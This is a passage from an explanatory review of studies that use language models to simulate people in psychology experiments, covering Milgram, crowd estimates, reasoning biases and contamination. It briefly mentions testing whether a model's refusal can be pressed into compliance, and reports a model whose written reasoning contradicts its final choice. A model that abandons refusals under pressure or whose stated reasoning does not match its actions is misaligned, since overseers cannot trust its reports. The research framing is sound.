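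None of these measures moral reasoning by itself, because a model can make the same choice for different reasons. It may stop because it has weighed the learner's pain against the value of the study, because its training discourages violent text, or because it has memorized that people in this experiment stop after 300 volts. To distinguish these reasons, researchers would have to change the morally relevant facts and keep the rest of the text as similar as possible. For example, the learner could ask to continue, or the experimenter could reveal that the shocks are harmless. A model that reasons about harm should respond to these changes, but not much to relabelled buttons. Its explanations would also need to predict its choices in new cases. Asking for a moral judgement afterwards is not enough, since many of Milgram's participants condemned what they were doing but continued.

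Milgram varied the pressure from an authority, while Solomon Asch studied conformity to a group. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) uses Asch's experiment to examine whether models recognise what they are given.

### Simulating experiments that would harm people

Milgram's procedure put people under extreme stress, and three of his 40 participants had uncontrollable seizures during fits of nervous laughter. Concern about such studies led to much stricter research standards. Simulations could let researchers explore similar situations without deceiving or distressing anyone. Aher and colleagues give the more serious example of studying what to say to a suicidal person, where an experiment on people could lead to deaths. They suggest that if future models were faithful enough, simulations could help researchers design better protocols.

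Researchers can normally check whether a simulation is faithful by comparing it with human results, but an experiment that is too harmful to run has none. They could first test a model on harmful experiments from the past, such as Milgram's variations, and trust it more if it predicted which changes raised or lowered obedience. However, those results are probably in its training data, and success on them might not carry over to a new situation. With suicide prevention, a confident but wrong prediction could lead to deaths, so a simulation would be better for suggesting ideas for careful human research than for replacing it.

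Niemi, Machery and Doris identified 20 later replications of Milgram's experiment with human participants, some closer to the original than others. In one, participants followed orders to make discouraging remarks to a supposed job applicant during an exam. Such studies still deceive people and can upset them, but they provide some human evidence to check a model against.

Aher and colleagues acknowledge that simulations raise their own ethical problems. Violent or degrading text can harm the people who write and read it, and people debate whether it is wrong to torture simulated agents. In 2023, the researchers knew of no law or research-ethics policy against mistreating such agents. A sentence in which Mr. Lopez panics is not evidence that the model feels panic, because the model would write similar sentences in a novel. But the researchers think some simulations should perhaps never be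 run, even if they are accurate.

Testing a model's own conduct is easier to justify, because the test can be useful even if the result looks nothing like Milgram's. If a program keeps asking until a refusal becomes a "PRESSED", its developers need to fix it, regardless of how the 40 men in Milgram's experiment at Yale behaved.

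## Why do simulated crowds know too much?

Guessing a quantity is simpler than deciding whether to obey an experimenter, and it has an undisputed correct answer. A simulated participant can therefore fail to resemble a person by answering correctly when a person would not.

In the best-known guessing experiment, people at a 1906 contest guessed the weight of an ox, and Francis Galton later analysed 787 of their guesses. The middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds (the interquartile range), but the median was only 9 pounds from the true weight, an error of less than 1%. Researchers call this effect the wisdom of crowds.

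### Why a crowd can beat its members

Galton's result concerns the median, but the effect is easiest to explain with the mean. Suppose n people guess a true value t, their guesses are g₁, …, gₙ, and the mean guess is m. Then

(m − t)² = (1/n) Σ(gᵢ − t)² − (1/n) Σ(gᵢ − m)².

In words, the squared error of the crowd's mean equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses.

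For example, three people guess how many beads are in a jar that holds 200. They say 170, 200 and 260, so their mean is 210. Their squared errors are 900, 0 and 3,600, which average 1,500. The squared distances from their mean are 1,600, 100 and 2,500, which average 1,400. The difference is 100, the square of the crowd's error of 10. The average member was off by 30, so the crowd did better than its average member but worse than the person who said 200.

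Now suppose all three guess 210. The average squared error is 100 and the variance is 0, so the crowd is off by 10, just like each of its members. Adding a thousand more guesses of 210 would not reduce the crowd's error.

The identity doesn't show that more variety makes a crowd more accurate. If the third person says 320 instead of 260, the variance triples to 4,200, but the mean moves to 230 and the crowd's error triples too. Douven (2026) makes the general point in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that the three quantities in the identity cannot vary independently. A crowd does well when its members' estimates fall on different sides of the truth, so that their errors cancel.

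### One answer from 1,500 people

Aher and colleagues simulated a crowd answering ten general-knowledge questions. They took five from a 2013 study by Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues, in which 52 people answered them, and wrote five more. They combined their 500 surnames with "Mr.", "Ms." and "Mx." to make 1,500 simulated participants. In each prompt, they stated that the person could not look anything up and had to make a best guess if unsure. The model then filled in a whole number.

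The table gives the median answer to each of the five older questions, with the interquartile range in brackets. Davinci is the largest GPT-3 base model. Text-davinci-002 came closest to matching people in the bargaining and garden-path experiments.

| | Correct | People | davinci | text-davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (180) | 206 (0) |
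| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) | 660 (0) |
| 100 °C in Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a Martian year | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 366 (322) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 340 (2) | 340 (0) |

An interquartile range of 0 means that at least half the simulated participants gave the same answer. With text-davinci-003, a later model, most of them gave the exact correct answer to all ten questions. Aher and colleagues call this the hyper-accuracy distortion.

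The human crowd's median answers were within 8% of the truth on the questions about bones, Fahrenheit and the speed of sound. But its median for aluminium was off by 420 degrees, and its median for Mars was the length of a year on Earth. A faithful simulation would have to reproduce these errors as well as the accurate answers.

Lack of variety and excess knowledge are also separate problems, although they usually appear together. When asked how many chromosomes a dog has, at least half of the participants simulated by text-davinci-002 said 38, but the correct answer is 78. The interquartile range was 0, as it was for aluminium, but here the most common answer was wrong, so taking the median could not correct the error.

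The distortion can affect ordinary uses of a model. For example, a model used as a science tutor would teach badly if it overestimated what its pupils know. Aher and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a story in which a five-year-old estimates how long a trip to the moon would take. The child, Alice, divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour, correctly gets about 3,982 hours, and converts this to 166 days.

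### Is instruction tuning to blame?

Aher and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning caused the distortion. It rewards a model for giving the correct answer, 660, and the model might keep doing so even when the prompt asks for Ms. Huang's guess. To test this, they compared davinci with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three later versions of GPT-3, which had presumably received increasing amounts of such training. The distortion was stronger in the later models, which is consistent with their hypothesis.

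But OpenAI had not published details of how it trained these models. They may also have differed in size, data or other training, and a model that has learned more facts will give more correct answers. A fairer test compares the same model before and after instruction tuning.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *SimBench* for 13 pairs of models, using a broad set of survey, decision and knowledge questions instead of Aher and colleagues' ten. They scored how closely each model predicted the distribution of human answers, where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming that people choose every option equally often. They also measured how much people disagreed on each question, from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (the answers are spread evenly).

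Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and reached zero at about 0.8 on the scale, above which tuning lowered the score. Hu and colleagues also found that tuning raised the score by 6.46 points directly, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, and lowered it by 1.74 points by making their answers less varied.

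Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the tuned models to state percentages, such as 30% for one option and 70% for another. They asked for percentages because these matched human answers much better than the tuned models' own probabilities did. Their comparison of the two kinds of model therefore probably understates how much variety tuning removes from simulated individuals.

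*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) gives two possible reasons for uniform answers. Some opinions may be over-represented in the training text, or training may reward a model for giving a group's most probable answer even when the model has learned that the group is divided. The losses that Hu and colleagues found favour the second explanation, because both models in each pair started from the same text.

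Instruction tuning is probably only part of the cause. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), base models also have difficulty suppressing knowledge when they simulate a less educated person. They make many typical human errors, but usually less often than people do. It seems likely that the excess knowledge comes from the training text and that tuning makes it harder to suppress.

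### Attempts to restore variety

If 1,500 names produce one answer, describing each person in more detail might produce more varied answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built a digital twin of each real person by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text. They then asked the people and their twins the same new questions. Across 19 studies, the twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 measures.

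The extra detail helped to tell people apart. The correlation between twins' and people's answers averaged 0.20, compared with 0.08 when the model had no personal information. But the twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no description than to those of the people they represented. On questions with correct answers, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge, even though each prompt included the person's own answers to 85 questions testing cognitive abilities. Peng and colleagues also tried different temperatures and newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best setup, GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, reached a correlation of only 0.23.

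Giving simulated participants different names or biographies doesn't make them independent either. In Bin Tareaf's *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), 24 copies of a model met in pairs and each proposed a name from a list of ten, until nearly all the pairs matched. When each copy saw the list in its own random order, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times as long in seven of eight models. Much of the apparent agreement had come from a preference that all the copies shared.

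Telling a model to know less works poorly, as Balog and Bakken (2026) found in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*. They had reading-test results from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11, and compared the models with about half of these pupils, who answered 68.7% of the questions correctly. They asked six models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might not always be correct. GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 98.5%. Random guessing scored 37.8%, yet its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was. The test's texts contained the information needed to answer, so the distortion is not limited to facts that a model remembers from training.

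Balog and Bakken then had the model read the text, write down at most four facts and answer from those facts alone. This cut the gap between simulated and real pupils' average scores from 28.7 to 12.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4, and from 28.5 to 3.1 for the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Keeping random facts worked about as well as keeping the ones the model picked as most important.

The simulated pupils now had average scores closer to the children's, but they often got different questions wrong. Between two groups of real pupils, the difficulty of individual questions had a correlation of 0.90. Between real pupils and the memory-limited models, it was 0.22 for GPT-5.4 and 0.30 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Balog and Bakken showed that average scores can match even when question difficulty does not, by changing randomly chosen correct answers to wrong ones until the averages agreed. The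 correlation was then close to zero.

Base models are another option because their answers stay more varied, but they follow the task less well. The best one that Hu and colleagues tested scored 15.9, compared with 40.8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Varied answers also don't necessarily resemble people's. Davinci's answers about aluminium varied more than people's, and its answers about Fahrenheit centred on 100, which few people would give if they knew that the two scales differ.

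The most promising remedy so far is to train models on human answers, which can restore much of the spread in those answers without accurately predicting what each person will say. In *BehaviorBench*, six leading general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, had standard deviations between 53% and 70% of the human ones. Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on human choices in psychology experiments, reached 93%, but it came only 18th of 20 models at predicting individual people. The researchers then fine-tuned two other models on about 650,000 examples, mostly of human behaviour. This improved the match with the distribution of human answers by 46% to 63%, but improved predictions about individuals by only 4% to 12%.

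### Pooling models for a better answer

Other researchers, by contrast, build crowds of models to get the most accurate estimate, so a model that knows the answer is a success. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, first tried the usual crowd questions, such as the dates of historical events, but had to drop them because the models recalled or looked up the answers. They switched to harder estimates and asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each question 30 times.

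Two of their results show when averaging helps. Gemini's estimates of how many units of blood people donate each day were off by 17% on average, but their mean was off by only 1%, because they fell on both sides of the truth. Claude's estimates of an unnamed retailer's share price were off by 22.55% on average, and their mean was off by just as much, because Claude made nearly the same underestimate every time.

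Combining different companies' models should help more if they make different mistakes. Douven asked 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate the probability of various events. The main test used 94 questions whose outcomes became known only after every model's training data ended, and the models could not search the web. Douven scored the forecasts by their average squared distance from the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

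The plain average of the 15 models scored 0.313, which was worse than always forecasting 50%. A formula that learned how to weight the models from 160 earlier questions scored 0.241. It gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others' than to models that were individually accurate. Nine of the 15 models had negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. The formula beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from a few large improvements.

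Models can also improve an estimate by discussing it. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar from photographs, then discussed their estimates in groups. The answers the groups agreed on were more accurate than the average of their members' first estimates. Earlier studies had found the same with people.

### Scoring a model that knows the answer

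In a pooling study, 660 is the best possible answer to the aluminium question, but in a simulation it is a serious error if most of the participants give it. GPT-4 therefore scores low for human-likeness on this question but not for reasoning about metals, and a benchmark that averaged the two scores would hide this difference. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for simulated learners, which it judges by whether they stay within what the learner could know, including the learner's misconceptions.

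The low score still shows a failure to estimate what other people know, a skill that teachers and novelists need. A model that gives everyone its own knowledge is not using that skill, but it may have it, and the way researchers ask may matter. The stated percentages in Hu and colleagues' study suggest that a model that answers 660 for each person in turn might describe the crowd more accurately if asked what percentage of people would know the answer.

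A high score for human-likeness can mislead too. The closest match in the table is text-davinci-002's estimate of the Martian year, with a median of 366 and a range of 322, against 365 and 376 for people. At least half of the same model's simulated participants gave the exact answer for aluminium, so its Mars estimates probably resembled people's because it could not reliably produce the right answer. A researcher can check by asking the model directly how long a Martian year is. If it answers 687 and its simulated crowd still centres on 365, the model is simulating people's ignorance rather than lacking the answer itself.

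## Do models make the same mistakes as people on reasoning tests?

Psychologists have designed reasoning puzzles on which most people who go wrong give the same wrong answer, whereas someone who doesn't know the melting point of aluminium could guess almost anything. A model's answer to such a puzzle can be correct, the usual human mistake, or a different mistake, so these puzzles can show how a model goes wrong as well as how often.

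### Four puzzles with a tempting answer

In Peter Wason's 1966 card selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." Only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule, so the correct choice is A and 7. Most people choose A and 4, although nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule. According to Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, under 10% of people choose correctly when the rule is arbitrary, as it is here.

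Wason attributed the mistake to confirmation bias, a tendency to look for cases that fit a rule. Later psychologists preferred matching bias, a tendency to choose whatever the rule mentions. The two explanations predict different choices when the rule contains "not". If a vowel must *not* have an even number behind it, the 4 could break the rule, so someone looking for confirmation should not choose it. People still tend to choose A and 4, as matching bias predicts, and those cards are now the correct answer.

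The second puzzle comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short problems. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The usual explanation is that people subtract $1 from $1.10 using fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and don't check the result using slow, deliberate thinking (System 2).

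The third describes a woman called Linda as outspoken, bright and politically active, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and an active feminist. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable than the first. People usually choose it anyway, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who devised the problem, argued that people judge how closely Linda resembles each description instead of how probable it is.

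The last kind of puzzle is a syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from two statements. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) gives this example: all students read, and some people who read also write essays, therefore some students write essays. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the readers who write essays might all be people who aren't students. Replacing "write essays" with "are professors" keeps the argument's form but makes people much less likely to call it valid. They seem to judge the conclusion instead of the argument, which psychologists call belief bias. In one well-known experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

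### GPT-3 and the famous versions

Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 gave the same wrong answers people usually give to the Linda problem and all three items of the Cognitive Reflection Test. On the card task, it correctly chose A and 7.

GPT-3 gave strange answers when Binz and Schulz made small changes to these familiar puzzles. When they listed the cards in the Wason selection task as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K, which is neither the correct answer nor the usual mistake. They also changed the bat-and-ball problem to say that the bat costs $1 more than the *bat*, which makes no sense, and GPT-3 still said that the ball cost 10 cents. Its original answer may therefore have come from the familiar wording rather than a hasty subtraction. But people may also miss the changed word.

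Binz and Schulz also gave GPT-3 more than 13,000 choices between gambles, and it did better than chance but worse than people. They tested it for six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people, and it showed three. For example, it preferred a guaranteed prize to a gamble with a slightly higher expected value.

### Believable conclusions and familiar rules

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new puzzles and gave them to people and to five models: Chinchilla, three versions of Google's PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5. Like the people, all five models judged syllogisms more accurately when a valid argument had a believable conclusion or an invalid one had an unbelievable conclusion. The syllogisms that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, even among syllogisms of the same kind.

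In the card task, the researchers compared arbitrary rules with realistic ones. Earlier studies had shown that people do far better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Most people see that they need to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink.

Participants in the new experiment had to choose exactly two cards. There are six possible pairs, so guessing would succeed one time in six, and participants as a whole did not do significantly better. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance, but only with realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people. They too did better with realistic rules, although the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five models.

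The models resembled people more in their scores than in their mistakes. People's most common mistake was to choose the two cards that the rule mentioned. Models did this less often, but more often chose a card that the rule didn't mention, like Wason's K. This difference depended partly on the scoring method, which adjusted each answer's probability for how likely its wording was to begin with. Without that adjustment, some models' mistakes looked more like people's.

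Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways a model could acquire belief bias. It could copy bad arguments that people have written. Or, because most statements in its training text are believable, it could learn to favour believable conclusions as a way to predict the text better. People might acquire the bias for a similar reason, since most situations they meet are familiar. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The two instruction-tuned models had no consistent advantage over the base models, so instruction tuning alone doesn't remove the bias.

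### Mistakes that appeared and then vanished

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) compared OpenAI models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 on 150 new problems based on the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the tempting answer is 40. The study also tested 455 people, not counting those who admitted using outside help. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer.

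| | Correct | Usual human mistake | Other mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| text-davinci-003, told to use algebra | 28 | 29 | 43 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 |
| GPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4, told not to explain its reasoning | 88 | 10 | 2 |

The earliest models mostly gave answers that no careful person would give, such as GPT-1's "a lot". As the models grew, they understood the questions well enough to make the same mistake as people, and text-davinci-003 made it more often than people did. ChatGPT rarely made it. The journal version, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023), presents this rise and fall as its main result.

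Telling text-davinci-003 to use algebra made it give the typical human wrong answer much less often, but it mostly gave other wrong answers instead, because it often set up or solved the equations badly. A model that makes fewer humanlike mistakes therefore isn't necessarily reasoning better. Correct answers can also be misleading. Two small GPT-3 models got 15% of the problems right, and nearly all of those were modelled on this one: if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is 5 minutes, which these models could give without reasoning because they tended to repeat the most frequent number in any prompt.

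Model size probably doesn't explain why the mistake disappeared, because OpenAI made ChatGPT's first model by training text-davinci-003 further. ChatGPT nearly always wrote out its reasoning, which may have helped, but GPT-4 still solved 88% of the problems when told not to do this. The new training may also have included many similar puzzles. Hagendorff and colleagues showed that solved examples could help. When they put 30 into the prompt, text-davinci-003 went from 0% to about 78% correct on problems like the potato and camera.

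Another test used questions with a false assumption. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people often say two, although the Ark was Noah's. On 50 new questions of this sort, people noticed the false assumption 26% of the time, text-davinci-003 18% and GPT-4 88%. Practice on similar puzzles is a less convincing explanation here, because no formula solves all of these questions. But ten or more solved examples raised text-davinci-003 to over 64%, presumably because they revealed that the questions contained a trick.

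People become familiar with these puzzles too, and *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) describes a dispute about whether familiarity has weakened the Cognitive Reflection Test. Large studies found that the test still predicts people's behaviour after repeated exposure, but a version with altered numbers predicted it better than the original.

*Illusions of reflection* (2025) asked models to write four new test items instead of solving existing ones. Each item needed an answer that seemed obvious but was wrong, needed a single correct answer, and had to differ meaningfully from published items. When an item failed an automatic check, the model explained the failure, wrote advice for itself and tried again. The study reports systematic failures, which suggests that solving these puzzles and understanding why their wrong answers are tempting are separate abilities.

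### Similar scores, different mistakes

A person and a model can get the same score on a reasoning test while making different mistakes. Suppose each fails 40 out of 100 problems. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will fail about 16 of the same problems (40% of 40). If they find the same problems hard, the overlap could be as high as 40. Even a large overlap can be misleading, since two very different systems might both fail the longest problems. The evidence of similarity is stronger if they also give the same wrong answers, and if the same changes, such as using a more familiar rule, help both.

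*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024) classified the answers that seven models gave to classic tasks, including tests of the conjunction fallacy. Most of the wrong answers were not the mistakes people are known to make on these tasks. GPT-3.5 made those mistakes most often, but in only 21.7% of its answers. As Binz and Schulz had done, the study also counted correct answers as human-like, though only if they were well reasoned. By this measure, GPT-4 was the most human-like model, with 73.3% of its answers counted as human-like, and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was the least, with 8.3%.

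### Card selection in 2026

Abe and colleagues gave nine open models 160 new card problems. Half had arbitrary rules, and half had rules about duties, for example, that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled. The rules came in versions with and without "not", as in the human tests of matching bias. An answer was correct only if it included both of the right cards and no others.

The table gives results for five of the models, in percentages. The first two models reason before they answer without being prompted to. The last two columns show how often each model, given an arbitrary rule, chose the card equivalent to Wason's 4, which is always a mistake. If matching bias causes that mistake, a model should make it more often when the rule names what is on the card.

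| | Correct, duties | Correct, arbitrary | Chose wrong card, named | Chose wrong card, not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0 | 70.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 98.8 | 60.0 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5 | 38.8 | 70.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 15.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2 | 21.2 | 67.5 | 20.0 |

All nine models did better on rules about duties than on arbitrary rules, as people do. But the rules about duties also described familiar situations, while the arbitrary rules joined things with no sensible connection, so familiarity might explain the whole difference. Testing a familiar rule that imposes no duty would help separate the effect of familiarity from that of duty.

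The last three models in the table made the same mistake as people, apparently because of matching bias, and Gemma 3 27B is the clearest case. The two reasoning models chose the wrong card less often when the rule named it, so matching bias cannot explain their mistakes. The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the evidence for matching bias in the other models. Each percentage comes from 40 problems, so gpt-oss-120b chose the wrong card 2 times when the rule named it and 10 times when it did not. Two further reasoning models showed only small differences in the same direction.

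Asking Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step in writing raised its score on problems about duties from 62.5% to 83.8%, but lowered its score on problems about arbitrary rules from 52.5% to 45.0%.

Results on one puzzle also don't carry over to all human biases. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with people in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models consistently beat people on card selection, but on questions about how common certain words are, they made mistakes like those of people who rely on the examples that come to mind most easily. The results varied significantly with both the model and the language. Changing the language doesn't change a problem's logic, so a model that relied only on logic should have performed the same in all three languages.

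### Thinking mode and money

Choices about money have a normative answer if the chooser wants only to maximise expected value. A coin flip that wins $12 or loses $10 has an expected value of 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 10 = $1, so the chooser should accept it. Many people would refuse because losing money bothers them more than winning the same amount pleases them. If someone counts each dollar lost as λ dollars, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 10λ to them, which is negative when λ is above 1.2.

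Tak and colleagues offered models coin flips with every combination of wins and losses from $5 to $14. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B showed almost no loss aversion: its λ, the weight given to losses relative to gains, was close to 1. It also weighted probabilities nearly as stated, while people tend to distort them. Across several families of models, thinking made preferences more consistent. For example, a model that preferred A to B and B to C was more likely to prefer A to C with thinking on.

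Thinking did not remove every departure from rational choice, and one that remained was the reverse of a human bias. People usually demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect and often attribute to loss aversion. A model without loss aversion should set the two prices about equal, but Qwen3-4B would sell items such as mugs and notebooks for $5.17 on average and pay up to $7.89 for them. A trader could gain $2.72 each time by selling it an item for $7.89 and buying it back for $5.17. The other models tested also set lower prices for selling than for buying.

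Tak and colleagues suspected that the model took selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted, so they told it that the item was a gift and that someone else had asked to buy it. But the model's asking price fell to $4.13. They suggest that models trained to be helpful may name a price that seems fair to the other person instead of one that favors their own side.

Other human biases were stronger in the models than in people. People tend to prefer a bet with known odds, such as drawing a red ball from an urn with 25 red and 25 black, to the same bet with an unknown mixture. Most of the models preferred the known odds almost every time, far more often than people do. The instruction-tuned Olmo 3 7B followed the order in which the options appeared, which made it seem to have no preference. Emotions also had exaggerated effects. Fear makes people gamble less, and Qwen3-4B never gambled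 when the prompt told it to act even mildly afraid.

A model's written reasoning also doesn't reliably explain its choices. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B wrote a long passage concluding that it should respond "Indifferent", and then chose $30. These models are all small or medium-sized open models, so the leading commercial models may well set more sensible prices.

### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

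In motivated reasoning, people process information in a way that leads to a conclusion they already want, whereas in the puzzles so far they go wrong without caring what the answer is. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) reran four American political studies, with 8,558 human participants in total, on ten models from five companies. In one of the original studies, people read a summary of a 2007 energy law. Some also learned what each party's leaders thought of it, and that they would later have to justify their own party preference. This group's opinions moved towards their party's position. People who expected to justify their opinion of the law itself gave much the same answers as a control group.

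The researchers ranked the conditions of each study by how much they raised support for a policy, then compared the human and model rankings using Kendall's τ. τ is the share of pairs of conditions that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. GPT-4o mini had the closest match, with a τ of 0.53 in the energy study. Leaving ties aside, this means it ordered about 76% of pairs the same way as people did. But its τ was −0.26 in a study about oil drilling and immigration, and no model had a strong match in any study.

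The models had no party, however, so it is unclear which conclusion motivated reasoning should have led them to favor. Pate and colleagues compared them with Democratic participants where they could, because most models lean left, but giving left-leaning answers is not the same as being loyal to a party. In one study, describing participants' demographics to some of the models did not make them match the participants either. Other researchers have reported motivated reasoning in models playing people with political identities.

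Lacking this human bias doesn't make the models impartial judges of evidence. In two of the studies, participants also rated the arguments for and against each policy. Across conditions, people's support for a policy closely followed their ratings of the arguments (τ = 0.79 in one study and 0.90 in the other). The model closest to people across both studies, o3-mini, had 0.67 and 0.66. A model that based its opinions purely on the arguments should have higher figures than these. The human figures don't prove good reasoning, though, because people who already like a policy may rate the arguments for it as stronger.

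Many models also declined to answer. Only three of the ten gave enough usable answers in all four studies, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did not give enough in any. Some conditions led to more missing answers than others, which could distort the comparison between them.

### Everyday mistakes and their causes

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, used more ordinary problems and looked inside the models for the cause of their mistakes. They gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with two possible endings. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. Turning around doesn't change where Chicago is, so the answer is north. Both people and models did better on questions like this when they were about cities than when they were about nearby objects, such as a painting.

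People answered 71% of the questions correctly. The model that matched them best, Gemma 4 12B, answered only 61% correctly, but its performance across 22 groups of questions correlated with theirs at 0.89. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. Both matched people less well because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

Carelessness doesn't fully explain the human mistakes. When a second group of people got another look at the questions they had missed, a wrong first answer made another wrong answer much more likely, and they wrote explanations defending their choices. But some of the "mistakes" may be reasonable. In one scenario, coffee is on a table and Ali turns on the stove. Asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people gave the intended answer, colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% did. People often heat stew on a stove but rarely heat coffee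 on one, and a reader may assume that the writer mentioned the stove for a reason. As with the question about the deer, people and models may agree because they make the same sensible guess about what a sentence implies.

To find out why the models behaved like people, Studdiford and Lupyan studied attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. They ran a model on a sentence such as "The painting is North of Ali" and replaced one head's output with the output it produced for a different sentence. Changing "painting" to "mountain" should not affect the answer, while changing "North" to "South" should. They called a head content-sensitive if the first kind of swap affected the model's answer more, and abstraction-sensitive if the second kind did.

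Studdiford and Lupyan then switched off heads of each type. In Gemma 4 12B, switching off content-sensitive heads weakened the match with people more than switching off random heads did, while switching off abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less. The main result also held across 15 models. They conclude that models resemble people because the models match patterns in a problem's content, and that people probably do much the same in everyday reasoning.

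The experiment supports the claim about models better than the claim about people, but the evidence for both is incomplete. Content-sensitive heads tend to come earlier in the model, so switching them off can disturb more of the later processing. Doing so also made the models less accurate, which suggests that general damage caused some of the lost resemblance to people. Switching off random heads from the same layers would be a fairer comparison. Nobody can run this experiment on a human brain, and people could make the same mistakes through a different process. The researchers also could not examine GPT-5.2 this way, because OpenAI does not release its internal workings, so they can't say whether it avoids human mistakes by reasoning more abstractly or by matching better patterns.

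## Is the model reasoning, or recognising a famous experiment?

A model may respond to a famous experiment like a person simply because its training data describe what people did. Researchers call this contamination. On an ordinary exam, contamination raises a model's score because the model has already seen the correct answers. In a replication, it can make the model look more human because the training data also include people's mistakes.

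### Four routes to the same result

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment in the 1950s, participants saw three lines of clearly different lengths and said which one matched a reference line. Before each participant answered, several other people in the room, who were secretly working with the experimenter, all gave the same wrong answer aloud. Almost anyone can get the answer right alone, but participants went along with the group in roughly 37% of these trials.

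Suppose a model reads a written version of this scene and also gives the group's answer. It could get there in at least four ways:

- It recalls text. Its training data contained this task followed by the conforming answer, and it continues the text in the same way.
- It recognises the experiment and acts out the expected result, as a psychology student might do to please the experimenter.
- It follows a hint in the wording. If the prompt mentions a "conformity experiment", that phrase may be enough, even for a model that has never read about Asch.
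- It has a standing tendency to agree with a majority.

Only a standing tendency would tell us much about how the model behaves outside experiments. Researchers can test for one by removing the experiment's name, or by keeping its structure and replacing the familiar content, for example with strings of invented symbols instead of lines. The table shows what should happen to the effect in each case.

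| Source of the answer | Name removed | Content replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled text | Survives if the task is still familiar | Mostly disappears |
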